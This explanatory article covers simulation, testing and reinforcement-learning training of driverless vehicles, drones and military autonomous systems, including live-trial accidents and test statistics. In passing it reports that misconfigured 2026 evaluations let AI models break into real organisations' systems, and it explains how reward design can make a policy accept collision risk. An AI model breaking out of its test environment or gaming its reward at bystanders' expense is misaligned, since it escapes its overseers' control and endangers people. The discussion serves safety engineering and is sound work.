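# Simulating dangerous scenarios for robots and military systems: reasons, limits, accountability and oversight

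## What it means to simulate a dangerous scenario

Engineers use simulation to put robots, driverless vehicles and military autonomous systems through situations that could kill someone or destroy something expensive in real life. A computer replaces some or all of the physical world. It calculates what the machine's sensors would detect, sends that data to the machine's software, and calculates the effects of the software's commands. Some runs train the software and others test it. Armies, regulators and companies use the test results as part of the evidence for deciding whether to use the machine.

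In an invented example, a driverless truck (in military terms, an unmanned ground vehicle) is third in a supply convoy on a dirt road. The truck in front throws up dust, and the cameras and the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) lose most of their range. A jammer drowns out the satellite signal that the truck's software uses to compute its position. Then a pedestrian steps onto the road. The truck could manage any one of these problems. In dust alone, it could slowly follow its stored map, and with the signal jammed in clear air, it could steer by the edges of the road. With both at once, it has no reliable view or position, and it may be drifting toward the pedestrian.

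The jamming causes a position error that grows gradually. *Stochastic High Fidelity Simulation and Scenarios* (Gallo, 2021) simulates the flight of a small fixed-wing drone to test how it navigates without satellite signals. Such an aircraft falls back on inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, and its position estimate drifts slowly and unavoidably until the operator may lose the aircraft. A truck can slow this drift by also counting the turns of its wheels and checking its position against landmarks, but the dust hides the landmarks.

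Suppose the truck travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), takes half a second to detect a person and apply the brakes, and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It travels 5 metres before braking begins and another 10 before it stops, for a total of 15. If the sensors can detect a person through the dust at 20 metres, the truck stops with 5 metres to spare. If they can detect a person only at 12 metres, the truck hits the person at about 20 km/h. A simulator can repeat the encounter with detection at 20 metres, 19, 18 and so on without putting anyone at risk.

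A *scenario* describes a course of events, including the surroundings, the other actors, any faults and the timing. Timing matters because a pedestrian who steps out while dust is in the air poses a different problem from one who steps out a minute later, after it has settled. A scenario is *dangerous* if a wrong action by the system could kill, injure or destroy something costly. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a truck approaching a person its sensors have not detected. The same hazard can arise from dust, low sun or mud on a lens, so testers need many scenarios for each hazard.

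A system's *operating envelope* is the set of conditions in which its maker declares that it should work. Engineers of automated vehicles call it the operational design domain. If the truck's maker has declared graded roads, speeds up to 50 km/h and at least 40 metres of visibility, the dust has put the truck outside its envelope, and much then depends on whether its software detects this and stops. The US Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testers of military AI, has testers evaluate how well users can predict a system's actions across the envelope and outside it.

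The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the system senses into what it does. In the truck, it takes camera images, laser echoes and speed as input and outputs steering and braking commands. Hand-written code often surrounds it, such as a rule that applies the brakes whenever something solid comes within a set distance.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines a *model* as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a thing or process, and a *simulation* as a method for running a model over time. For the truck, the simulator repeats a short cycle, perhaps a hundred times per simulated second. It computes the image and laser echoes for the truck's current position, including the effects of dust. The policy turns these into a steering angle and a brake pressure. A model of the truck's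 motion then advances the truck by a hundredth of a second, and other models move the pedestrian and the dust. An error in any of these models, such as simulated dust that scatters too little laser light, directly affects the result.

### Training, testing and simulators for people

The same simulated road can serve different purposes, depending on what the runs change. In *training*, the runs are used to change the policy. In *testing*, the policy stays the same and the engineers learn more about it. In a simulator for human operators, such as a flight simulator, the runs build the operator's skills.

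These uses can overlap. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends involving operators early, so that experts help train the machine's software while getting used to it. That seems sensible, but if the operators and software do better together in the next exercise, the score alone won't show which improved. The guidebook also distinguishes systems that learn offline and are "frozen" after training from systems that keep learning from live input. If a system keeps learning after a test, the policy that was tested may have changed a week later.

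Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers also may not evaluate a system's operational performance with the data developers used to train it. They use an independent test set that shares no items with the training data and that the developers never see. They include conditions that differ from those in training, as well as some erroneous inputs.

Even a test with new scenarios can be misleading if it runs in the simulator used for training. *Learning-based Traversability Costmap for Autonomous Off-road Navigation* (2024) used one simulator, Gazebo, both to train and to test a wheeled robot's navigation on a steep hillside and in a dense forest. The researchers adjusted the tall grass so that the robot could push through it against some resistance. If simulated grass gives way more easily than real grass, a robot can learn to rely on that in training, and doing so will also improve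 its results when it is tested in the same simulator.

Many policies come from *reinforcement learning*, in which software improves by trial and error. Designers write a reward, a number that the simulator gives after each action, such as one point for every metre travelled in lane and minus a thousand for striking a person. At first the policy acts almost at random. After each batch of episodes (runs from start to finish), the training program makes actions that led to higher totals more likely. The total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. With ten decisions a second and γ at 0.99, a collision five seconds ahead counts about 60 per cent as much as an immediate one. The policy learns whatever behaviour raises the total, so if keeping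 pace with the convoy adds more than rare collisions subtract, the truck will keep pace even when that risks a collision. The Department of Defense's manual of December 2024 leaves reinforcement learning out of its scope until test procedures for it mature.

### Kinds of simulation

In a pure software simulation, everything is code, including the vehicle. For *Terrain-Aware Local Path Planning with Global DEM Data Integration* (2026), researchers used Blender, a 3-D graphics program, to build landscapes with steep slopes and abrupt pits. They then drove a software model of the Nanuk, a real unmanned ground vehicle from the company Compusult, across them. Pits are hard for a robot to detect because nothing stands above the ground to reflect a signal.

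Work of this sort can be done on a single desktop computer, as the hillside and forest experiments were. On a larger scale, *Off-Road Autonomy Validation Using Scalable Digital Twin Simulations Within High-Performance Computing Clusters* (2024), which had US Army support, spread simulations across a computing cluster and varied the conditions systematically to expose weaknesses in perception, planning and control. In the convoy case, dust degrades perception, a wrong position spoils the plan, and loose gravel makes the wheels harder to control.

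Engineers can also connect real hardware to a simulated world, an arrangement they call *hardware-in-the-loop*. They take the truck's actual onboard computer, and perhaps its brake actuators, and feed it artificial sensor signals. The onboard computer answers as it would on the road. This catches faults that pure software can hide, above all faults of timing. A policy that responds in 20 milliseconds on a fast desktop machine might need 200 on the truck's own busy processor, and at 10 metres per second the difference costs 1.8 metres of road. (The abbreviation HITL is a trap: some engineers use it for hardware in the loop, while in the Department of Defense's guidebook it means human in the loop.)

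A simulation that includes real hardware or real people has to run in real time. One that uses only software can run faster, which is much of its appeal. But according to the guidebook, decision software optimised for real time may behave unrealistically at higher speeds.

Armed forces sort simulations differently, by asking whether the people and the equipment are real.

| Kind | People and equipment | In the convoy case |
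|---|---|---|
| Live | Real people operate real systems | Soldiers and real trucks on a test range, with a dummy for the pedestrian |
| Virtual | Real people operate simulated systems | A convoy commander at a console supervises simulated trucks |
| Constructive | Simulated people operate simulated systems | A program moves the trucks, the jammer's crew and the pedestrian |

People may enter inputs into a constructive simulation, but according to AcqNotes, a defence-procurement reference site, they take no part in determining the outcome.

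The scheme is less precise than the table makes it look. Definitions vary widely and keep changing, according to *Live Virtual Constructive (LVC) Considerations*, a Naval Postgraduate School note for its students. The categories also date from a time when the operator was a person, and none of them covers simulated people operating real equipment, which is close to what happens when software controls a real truck.

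In practice, testers combine live, virtual and constructive elements. Sandia National Laboratories' *LVC (Live-Virtual Constructive)* describes weighing cost, safety and security to choose how many assets should be real and how many simulated. A team might drive a real truck along an empty range while a computer inserts a simulated pedestrian into its sensor data. The Department of Defense advises programmes to begin with mostly constructive elements and to add virtual and live ones as the system matures. Its guidebook gives a similar progression for aircraft software, from a physics model to a small drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to a stand-in fighter such as the X-62A VISTA, and finally to the aircraft it was written for.

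### Verification, validation and accreditation

Before anyone relies on a simulated result, somebody has to show that the simulation is trustworthy. *Verification* checks that the simulation does what its designers specified. If they specified that the dust thins by half every four seconds, it should do so in the program. *Validation* checks that the simulation matches the real world closely enough for its purpose, for example that the simulated laser echoes resemble those a real lidar returns in real dust. *Accreditation* is the official decision to accept the simulation for that purpose.

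The Department of Defense ties accreditation to a "specific intended use", a written statement of the problem the user wants to solve, how the user will run the simulation and what kind of output it will produce. Accrediting a dust model for choosing the distance between trucks therefore does not support a claim that the trucks will recognise pedestrians. *Fidelity*, how closely a simulation matches the real thing in the respects that matter for a given use, also depends on that use. For example, the pattern on a pedestrian's coat affects a camera's image but hardly changes a radar's reading.

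The same instruction requires the record to identify the version of the simulation, its limitations and the person or body that accredited it. It gives the Defense Intelligence Agency final authority over whether simulations accurately represent foreign forces and their capabilities, which would include the jammer in the convoy case. It makes the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency responsible for how simulations represent terrain.

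Engineers also use the word "validation" in two other senses, so a test report's claim that a team "validated the model" could mean any of three things. In the Department of Defense's guidebook, validation can mean assessing whether the finished system, rather than the simulation, meets the need for which the military ordered it. In machine learning, "validation data" are examples that developers set aside to tune a model during training.

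### Which systems

The machines discussed here include industrial robots on factory floors, mobile robots that move among people, automated vehicles on public roads, and drones. For most of them, the worst outcome is a collision or a crushed limb. An *autonomous weapon system* also uses force deliberately. Under the US directive on autonomy in weapons, such a weapon can choose its targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has picked.

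Many other military systems navigate, detect or advise, and never fire. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on small drones that fly without GPS, and *Threading the Needle* (2025) describes its May 2017 trials. In the final task, a drone had to cross dense scrub and open tarmac, enter a building through a roll-up door, reach a goal inside and fly back. Across all teams and tasks in that round, drones reached the goal in 49 of 303 runs and returned to the start in 23. These results are old, but the task still shows how demanding navigation alone can be. Advisory software is less visible, and the Department of Defense's guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, but a commander who follows a bad recommendation can do as much harm as a truck that misses a bend.

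Weapons are hard to distinguish from these other systems. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, a March 2026 news explainer, quotes a 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross that found "no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems".

The Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone in use in Ukraine, shows one difficulty. After a human picks the target, the drone can carry out the rest of the attack by itself, including the final strike. Under the US wording it appears semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the target. Yet no one has to steer it in the last seconds, and camera drones also track moving objects. If the target passed behind a building and the software locked on to a different vehicle on the far side, the drone would be pursuing a vehicle that no operator chose.

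The other difficulty concerns software that runs far from the weapon. In early 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that bars its technology from directing autonomous weapons. It offered cloud-only deployment as a safeguard, arguing that a weapon that decides in real time needs its model on board, whereas OpenAI's models would stay in data centres. Transformer counters with a report in The Verge, in which a source with knowledge of the negotiations said that a model in the cloud could still power every step leading up to a strike, with no guarantee that a human oversees the last one. OpenAI responds that a human will stay in control wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires it. Such a model only detects and advises, but whether it is part of a weapon depends on what people and other machines do with its output.

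How a system is labeled affects which scenarios testers simulate. For a navigation aid, they would simulate lost signals and collisions. For a weapon, they also need to simulate a civilian walking into the line of fire and a soldier trying to surrender. They need those scenarios too for an advisory model whose output leads to a strike, and they need to include the human reviewer, working at the pace of the real job.

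## Why real-world trials are not enough

Engineers can also learn how a machine behaves in danger by running the real machine, and either waiting for something to go wrong or arranging for it to. The argument for using a simulator instead has four premises:

1. The failures that matter most are rare.
2. Staging them in the world endangers people or destroys equipment.
3. Waiting for them to happen by chance takes too long.
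4. A simulator can produce them cheaply and as often as engineers like.

Engineers should therefore simulate dangerous scenarios. This conclusion does not rule out live trials, but it rests on the unstated assumption that simulated failures resemble real ones closely enough for engineers to learn from them.

### How many failure-free trials are enough

Let p be the probability that a machine fails dangerously on any one trial. It gets through one trial safely with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that one trial doesn't affect the next. Testers commonly want 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some limit. In other words, a machine that fails exactly as often as the limit allows should have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through the whole test without a failure. So they set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solve for n, which gives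 n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and the formula becomes

n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p.

If a customer will accept a robot that fails dangerously on at most one mission in 100,000, the robot has to complete about 300,000 missions without a dangerous failure to show that it meets this limit. Twenty robots, each making five missions a day, would need more than eight years. One dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 missions. If the engineers then changed the software to fix the fault, they would strictly have to start again, because the earlier missions tested different software. This calculation also assumes that the test missions resemble the robot's later missions, so even 300,000 missions in dry weather would be poor evidence of how safe the robot is on ice.

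*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. It treats each mile as a trial. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, less than 0.5% of the distance needed.

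A run with no deaths is the most favourable case. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would kill three people, on average, in 275 million miles, so it would very probably fail the test. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far cars that sometimes fail would have to drive to estimate their failure rate or to show that it is lower than the human rate.

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
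|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

For the last row, they also required an 80 per cent chance that the test would detect the improvement if it existed. Smaller improvements take more miles to prove, and a car only 5 per cent better than human drivers at avoiding deaths would need 215 billion miles. The human death rate, which was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, also changes over time, so a car that beats today's drivers may not beat those of ten years from now.

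The table suggests a shortcut, which Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, proposed on a mailing list for safety engineers. He would count crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will still have them. He put the distance at about a million miles, or a year's driving for 100 cars at 10,000 miles each. (The table has 1.6 million for reported crashes. Including an estimate of the unreported ones brings it down to about 0.8 million.)

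Crash rates can stand in for death rates if driverless crashes are, on average, about as deadly as those involving human drivers. In the American figures, there is about one death for every 170 reported crashes. A car that rarely has minor collisions but sometimes fails to detect a stationary lorry at motorway speed could have fewer crashes than human drivers and more deaths. The risk of death also depends on who is hit, since seat belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians. Crash counts are useful because they are available early and will expose a bad system, but a low crash rate doesn't establish a low death rate.

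Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the required test distance in six weeks, and concluded that "widespread deployment will be the true test". Companies now run fleets much larger than the hundred cars in the 2016 calculation, so the argument that testing takes too long is weaker for cars than it was. It still holds for a military truck that an army buys in dozens. Testing 10,000 cars on public roads also puts the public at risk. If the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would kill about 30 people in those six weeks unless someone stopped them sooner.

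Real-world trials are better suited to finding common failures. If a machine fails on one trial in twenty, a team has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure in 60 trials, which it can run in a few weeks.

### What live trials have cost

Militaries and their suppliers found common faults in 2025 and 2026. Sometimes they lost the machine in the process, and sometimes people were nearby.

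Two accidents with drone boats happened off California in 2025. In June, a support boat was towing an autonomous vessel built by BlackSea Technologies when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The Navy stopped the test early and called on the Coast Guard and the harbour patrol for help, according to a DefenseScoop report in the AI Incident Database. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. In July, one boat stalled during a demonstration of the Pentagon's best drone boats. While officials were working on the software fault, another drone boat hit the stalled one in the side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water.

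A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error. The boats' onboard systems and the outside suppliers' autonomy software had failed to communicate properly. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

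Falling drones put people at risk over a wider area. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes an Air Force test summary from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. One Anduril Altius, a winged drone that can carry munitions, dropped from an aircraft and nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, and a second spiralled down in a separate test shortly afterwards. The drone news site DroneXL (2025) dates the crashes to November 2025. Neither account mentions injuries or explains what broke. At a US Army exercise in Germany that began in January 2025, Anduril's Ghost X, a small helicopter-like drone, spun out of control and came down near soldiers. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed.

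A larger aircraft, a prototype of the YFQ-42A, crashed on 6 April 2026, shortly after take-off in the California desert. The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The aircraft was a total loss, but no one was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president says the autopilot was a new design for this prototype.

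The worst injury had little to do with autonomy, since a spinning propeller is just as dangerous on a drone that a person flies by remote control. On 12 May 2026, during a training exercise on a boat off Texas, a Romanian Navy official caught her hand in the propeller of a V-BAT drone and lost two fingers, according to Jeans's Reuters report, *Drone crashes and severed fingers*. The same type of drone had partially severed a US Navy official's fingers in an earlier test. A former quality assurance manager had sued the maker, Shield AI, in 2022 and cited the danger of propeller strikes, according to eWeek's *Shield AI’s $12.7B Rise Faces Questions Over Drone Crashes, Severed Fingers*.

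These accidents are good evidence that live trials endanger people and destroy equipment, but not that the failures that matter are rare. The machines at Eglin and off California failed while doing ordinary things, such as taking off, flying level or sitting behind a towing boat, not in staged one-in-a-million events. The reports also don't include a failure rate. Anduril calls the incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and says the Altius has flown more than 2,000 hours, but Reuters could not find out how many of its test flights failed.

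Simulation might have caught some of these faults beforehand. A simulator could have exposed the YFQ-42A's error only if it got the aircraft's true weight and balance from a source other than the autopilot's calculation. If both had used the same wrong figure, the simulated aircraft would have flown normally. Connecting the boats' real onboard computers to the outside autonomy software in a laboratory would have been a sensible way to look for the communication faults.

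The military and its suppliers defend some of these losses as necessary for learning. Anduril's spokesperson described test failures as intentional. After the YFQ-42A crash, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, praised an approach that would "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. It is better to lose an aircraft over an empty desert than on a mission, and the YFQ-42A programme was flying again, with corrected software, within about six weeks. But his argument applies to failures that appear within a few dozen flights. An aircraft that fails once in 100,000 flights will almost certainly complete its test programme without a crash, even if the Air Force accepts more risk in testing.

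### What a simulator can repeat

For those rarer failures, the simulator's main advantage is that it can start at the dangerous moment, for example when the convoy truck meets a pedestrian in thick dust with its satellite signal jammed. If each encounter lasts 20 seconds, one computer running in real time can simulate 300,000 of them in 69 days, and a hundred computers can do it in about 17 hours. Engineers can then replay the worst encounter exactly and change one thing, such as the pedestrian's speed. On a real dirt road, the dust is different on every run, so if the truck behaves differently the second time, engineers can't be sure why.

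However, 300,000 simulated encounters don't amount to 300,000 missions. Most missions contain no such encounter. Suppose the truck hits the pedestrian in one simulated encounter out of 1,000, and a real convoy meets this combination of dust, jamming and pedestrian once in 500 missions. The estimated rate is then one collision in 500,000 missions. The first number comes from the simulator and the second has to come from the world, perhaps from convoy logs. If the logs are wrong by a factor of ten, so is the answer. (If the failures are rare even within the encounter, testers can steer the simulator towards them and correct the estimate afterwards.)

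Each extra simulated run costs little, but someone has to build the dust model and compare it with field measurements of real dust. A small team with a simple robot and an empty yard may learn more for its money by driving the robot there.

Test environments are not always isolated from the outside world. In 2026, misconfigured evaluations allowed AI models to break into real organisations' systems. A military simulator with a live connection to radios or vehicles could do damage in a similar way.

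Kalra and Paddock list simulation, accelerated testing, mathematical modelling and pilot studies among the methods that should supplement road testing. They warn that even all of these together may not establish a car's safety before it goes on sale. Their calculations show that road testing alone can't supply the evidence in time, but give no reason to think that a simulator can supply everything that is missing.

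### Expendable drones

One argument for real-world trials is that a drone designed to be destroyed in use may as well be destroyed in testing. In July 2026, the US Navy drove a drone boat with an explosive warhead into the USS Peleliu, a decommissioned assault ship, and blew a large hole at the waterline. A second drone boat filmed the strike without putting sailors at risk, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026) reports that two variants of German one-way attack drone passed live-fire trials in November, a step towards first deliveries before the end of the year.

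Real-world trials are enough for many purposes. Ukraine's sea drones cost close to $250,000 each, according to Reuters, so a trial of 60 would cost about $15 million. If all 60 hit their targets, the trial could show with 95 per cent confidence that the drones miss less than 5 per cent of the time. No simulator gives better evidence that the warhead explodes, and a navy at war may accept a weapon that works 19 times out of 20.

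Testing for rare failures is unaffordable when 300,000 trials, at $250,000 a boat, would cost $75 billion. Even with $1,000 drones, the trials would cost $300 million, excluding targets, ranges and crews. A cheap uncrewed vessel can also have an expensive crewed one next to it, like the support boat off California.

A more basic problem is that testers can risk losing a drone but can't endanger civilians to see whether it would hit them. In tests in September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry required each drone to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. This is a demanding live test of whether a drone hits its intended target, but not of whether it would also hit an ambulance that drove in between. To test for that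 kind of failure, testers need both a range with dummies and empty vehicles and a simulator. A range gives them real light and real camera noise, but only as many kinds of vehicle, street and crowd as they can afford to set up. A simulator lets them vary all of these, but with less realistic images.

### Evidence from combat

War exposes machines to conditions that testers didn't think of. Anduril sent about 40 of its early Ghost drones to Ukraine, where they struggled against Russian electronic warfare. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and jammed satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. A simulator built on the same misunderstanding would have contained the same error. The company sent an updated model in December 2023 and says it fixed the earlier problems.

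Data from combat can help correct a simulator, and an army with recordings of real jamming should put them into its simulations. But combat has serious drawbacks as a replacement for simulation. It covers one enemy, one landscape and one season at a time, and the enemy changes tactics in response. It also yields less data than people might expect, as an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia shows.

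On 6 July 2026, operators sent about six small drones into the city towards a petrol station, with no radio link to control them. The software on one drone chose its own target, most likely propane tanks of the kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three. The Hindustan Times draws this account from a New York Times investigation, and there is no sign that the attack was a trial. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, so whoever launched them would have received no video of what went wrong. Ukrainian investigators worked out what had happened from the wreckage, which left them with more evidence about the miss than the drones' makers had.

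Even with perfect recordings, engineers would learn about this failure only after it had killed people. Before the launch, they could have simulated a propane tank beside an occupied apartment building. They might not have thought to do so, though, and combat can reveal failures that no one imagined.

### Readier to deploy

One objection to simulation, which applies to careful programmes as well as imitative ones, is that it may lead people to deploy machines sooner. If live trials would take eight years and a simulator takes a weekend, a commander short of trucks or a firm short of money gets a favourable test report much earlier and may deploy much earlier. Any fault that the simulator missed is still in the machine. On a test range, that fault would mostly endanger staff who know the machine is experimental and can stop the trial, but on a public road or in a village it endangers whoever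 happens to be there, without their consent.

The number of machines also matters. A robot that just meets the limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 missions looks very safe, but a thousand of them, each making ten missions a day, will have a dangerous failure about every ten days. If simulation makes it easier to approve a fleet that large, it can increase the total harm to bystanders even though each robot is as safe as its maker promised.

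Helfrich's remark about taking risk in tests instead of operations also applies here. Adding simulation to live flights finds more faults before service. If a programme cuts live flights because the simulated ones went well, some faults that would have destroyed a prototype in the desert will appear in service instead.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Buyers are eager with or without simulators. For example, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million, on the day of the Air Force demonstration at Eglin. Officials must have settled the purchase earlier, so the timing doesn't show that they ignored the crashes. A simulator can also slow deployment by revealing a collision that no one would have seen on the range. Much depends on whether the programme has decided in advance which live trials it must run, however good the simulated results are.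 Otherwise, each good result becomes a reason to skip the next expensive trial.

Defenders of early deployment reply that delay also causes deaths. Kalra warned that if safety standards are too strict, the widespread deployment that would test driverless cars might never happen, while human drivers keep killing more than 30,000 Americans a year. This argument is strong on public roads, because the pedestrian who bears the risk of a driverless car also benefits if it turns out safer than a human driver. It is much weaker for the convoy, because an uncrewed truck spares the soldiers who would have driven it, while the villager on the dirt road takes on any extra risk from the software and may gain nothing.

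Kalra and Paddock propose pilot studies of self-driving cars before widespread use, with developers, insurers, the government and consumers sharing the liability. This would at least provide money to compensate people who are harmed. But a pedestrian hit by a car during such a study is not a consumer, and would have to seek compensation from the other three. A villager harmed in a foreign army's trial would have to seek it from that army.

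## How machines are trained on simulated failures

Engineers usually train a policy on a great many dangerous encounters before testing it on them. Training repeats a loop in which the policy acts, the simulator computes what happens, and a training program adjusts the policy. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop in detail for Swift, a small four-rotor racing drone. Swift's designers trained it in simulation to race human champions through a real course of square gates.

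### One pass through the loop

The *state* is everything the simulator tracks at one instant. For Swift, that means the drone's position, orientation, velocity, rotation and motor speeds. The *observation* is what the policy receives, which for Swift is a list of 31 numbers. Fifteen give the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, twelve locate the corners of the next gate, and four repeat the policy's previous command. On the real drone, software computes the estimates from camera and inertial sensor data, so they can be wrong.

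The *action* is the policy's command, in this case the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each of three axes. The simulator applies the command, computes the next state and returns a *reward*:

r = r_progress + r_view + r_smooth − r_crash

The progress term rewards the drone for getting closer to the next gate, and the view term rewards it for pointing its camera at the gate. The smoothness term discourages jerky commands. The crash term is zero unless the drone hits a gate or leaves the permitted space, in which case the drone loses 5 points and the episode ends.

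Then comes the *update*. The training program trains two neural networks side by side: the policy, and a critic that predicts how much reward is still to come. In its simplest form, the update compares the critic's prediction with what happened:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the critic's prediction before the action, r is the reward for the action, V(s′) is the prediction for the state that followed, and γ is the discount factor. If A is positive, the action turned out better than the critic predicted, and the program makes that action more likely in similar situations. If A is negative, the program makes it less likely.

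Suppose the convoy truck keeps its speed as the dust thickens. The critic predicted 10 points beforehand. The truck earns 1 point for the distance covered, but the critic now predicts −50, because earlier trucks in this position often hit someone. With γ at 0.99, A is 1 − 49.5 − 10 = −58.5. The policy becomes less likely to maintain the truck's speed in thickening dust, even if this truck hits no one.

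During training, Swift's critic receives the drone's exact position and velocity, which the real drone can only estimate. The critic can use this information because the real drone runs only the policy. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, limits how far one update can change the policy, so that a few unusual episodes don't undo earlier progress.

Kaufmann and colleagues ran 100 simulated drones in parallel. Each started at a random gate and flew for up to 1,500 steps, so the training updates drew on every part of the course. A single workstation computed the drones' 100 million total steps in 50 minutes.

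### Putting danger into the loop

A policy learns only from what happens in its training episodes. Ordinary convoy missions contain few emergencies, so engineers inject faults. They cut the satellite signal, blind a camera or delay the brakes by a fifth of a second. They also vary the timing, because if the signal always fails ten seconds into a run, the policy may learn to prepare for that moment.

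*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to increase the share of dangerous moments in simulated air combat. The Lockheed Martin software combined three policies for flying an F-16 with a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. The researchers trained two of the three mostly from positions in which one aircraft already had the other in its line of fire. They also gave both aircraft ten times the normal "health" so that these moments lasted longer before one lost.

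This kind of training can make a policy too cautious. A truck that meets a hidden pedestrian in half its training episodes will probably learn to drive very slowly through any dust, so designers have to include enough uneventful runs.

If the first episodes are too hard, the policy never succeeds and has little to learn from. A *curriculum* starts with easy scenarios and makes them harder as the policy improves. The Lockheed Martin software first fought simple scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added harder ones, including earlier versions of the software itself. Later, the training program used recent results to match the software more often with opponents it had trouble beating. Each opponent had to make up between 0.2% and 11.7% of the fights.

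Fighting its own copies gives a policy an adversary that learns too. In the convoy case, a second policy could control the jammer and earn a point whenever the truck failed. As the truck got better at coping with constant jamming, the jammer might learn to switch on just as the dust rose. Designers have to limit the adversary to things that could really happen. Otherwise, a policy that controls the pedestrian will win by stepping out a metre in front of the bumper, and the truck will learn nothing from a collision that it had no way to avoid. (Testers also use adversaries of this kind to search for failures in a finished policy.)

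A crash penalty can start before the crash. In the Lockheed Martin team's simulator, an aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost the fight. The team subtracted this amount from the reward at every step, with h as the altitude in feet:

4 / (1 + e^((h − 1300)/20))

The penalty is about 0.03 at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 and almost exactly 4 at 1,000, so the policy can learn to pull up without first hitting the limit. Swift's penalty does not increase as the drone nears a gate, so a drone that avoids hitting one by a centimetre loses nothing.

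### A limit on expected harm

Even with a penalty of 1,000 points per collision, the truck gains by speeding through dust if this earns 2 extra points per run and causes fewer than one extra collision in 500 runs. Designers may find it hard to say how many metres of progress a collision is worth. They can instead state how many collisions they will accept:

maximise E_π[Σ γᵗ rₜ] over π, subject to E_π[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

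Here π is the policy, and E_π is the average over the runs it produces in the simulator. Σ sums over the steps of a run, t is the step number, and γ is the discount factor. At each step, rₜ is the reward and cₜ is the *cost*, a separate number that records harm, such as 1 when the truck hits a person and 0 otherwise. The limit on the average total cost is d.

If a collision ends the run and designers set γ to 1 in the cost sum, the average total cost equals the probability of a collision per run. Setting d to 0.001 then allows an average of one collision per 1,000 runs. A γ below 1 would give later collisions less weight, which is hard to justify when they do as much harm as early ones.

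A common way to solve the problem is to maximise the reward minus λ × (c − d), where c is the collision rate, d is the highest rate the designers will accept, and λ is an adjustable weight. The training program finds a suitable λ by raising it while c exceeds d and lowering it when c falls below d.

The limit applies only to the average across simulated runs. A truck that always hits the pedestrian in one kind of dust can still meet the limit if that dust is rare enough in those runs. Engineers can set a separate limit for each kind of dust, but only for the kinds they have thought of.

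Engineers can also put a filter between the policy and the machine to check every command as the machine runs. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one on the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. The filter keeps the aircraft within its flight limits by smoothly blending the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. In flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, the filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits.

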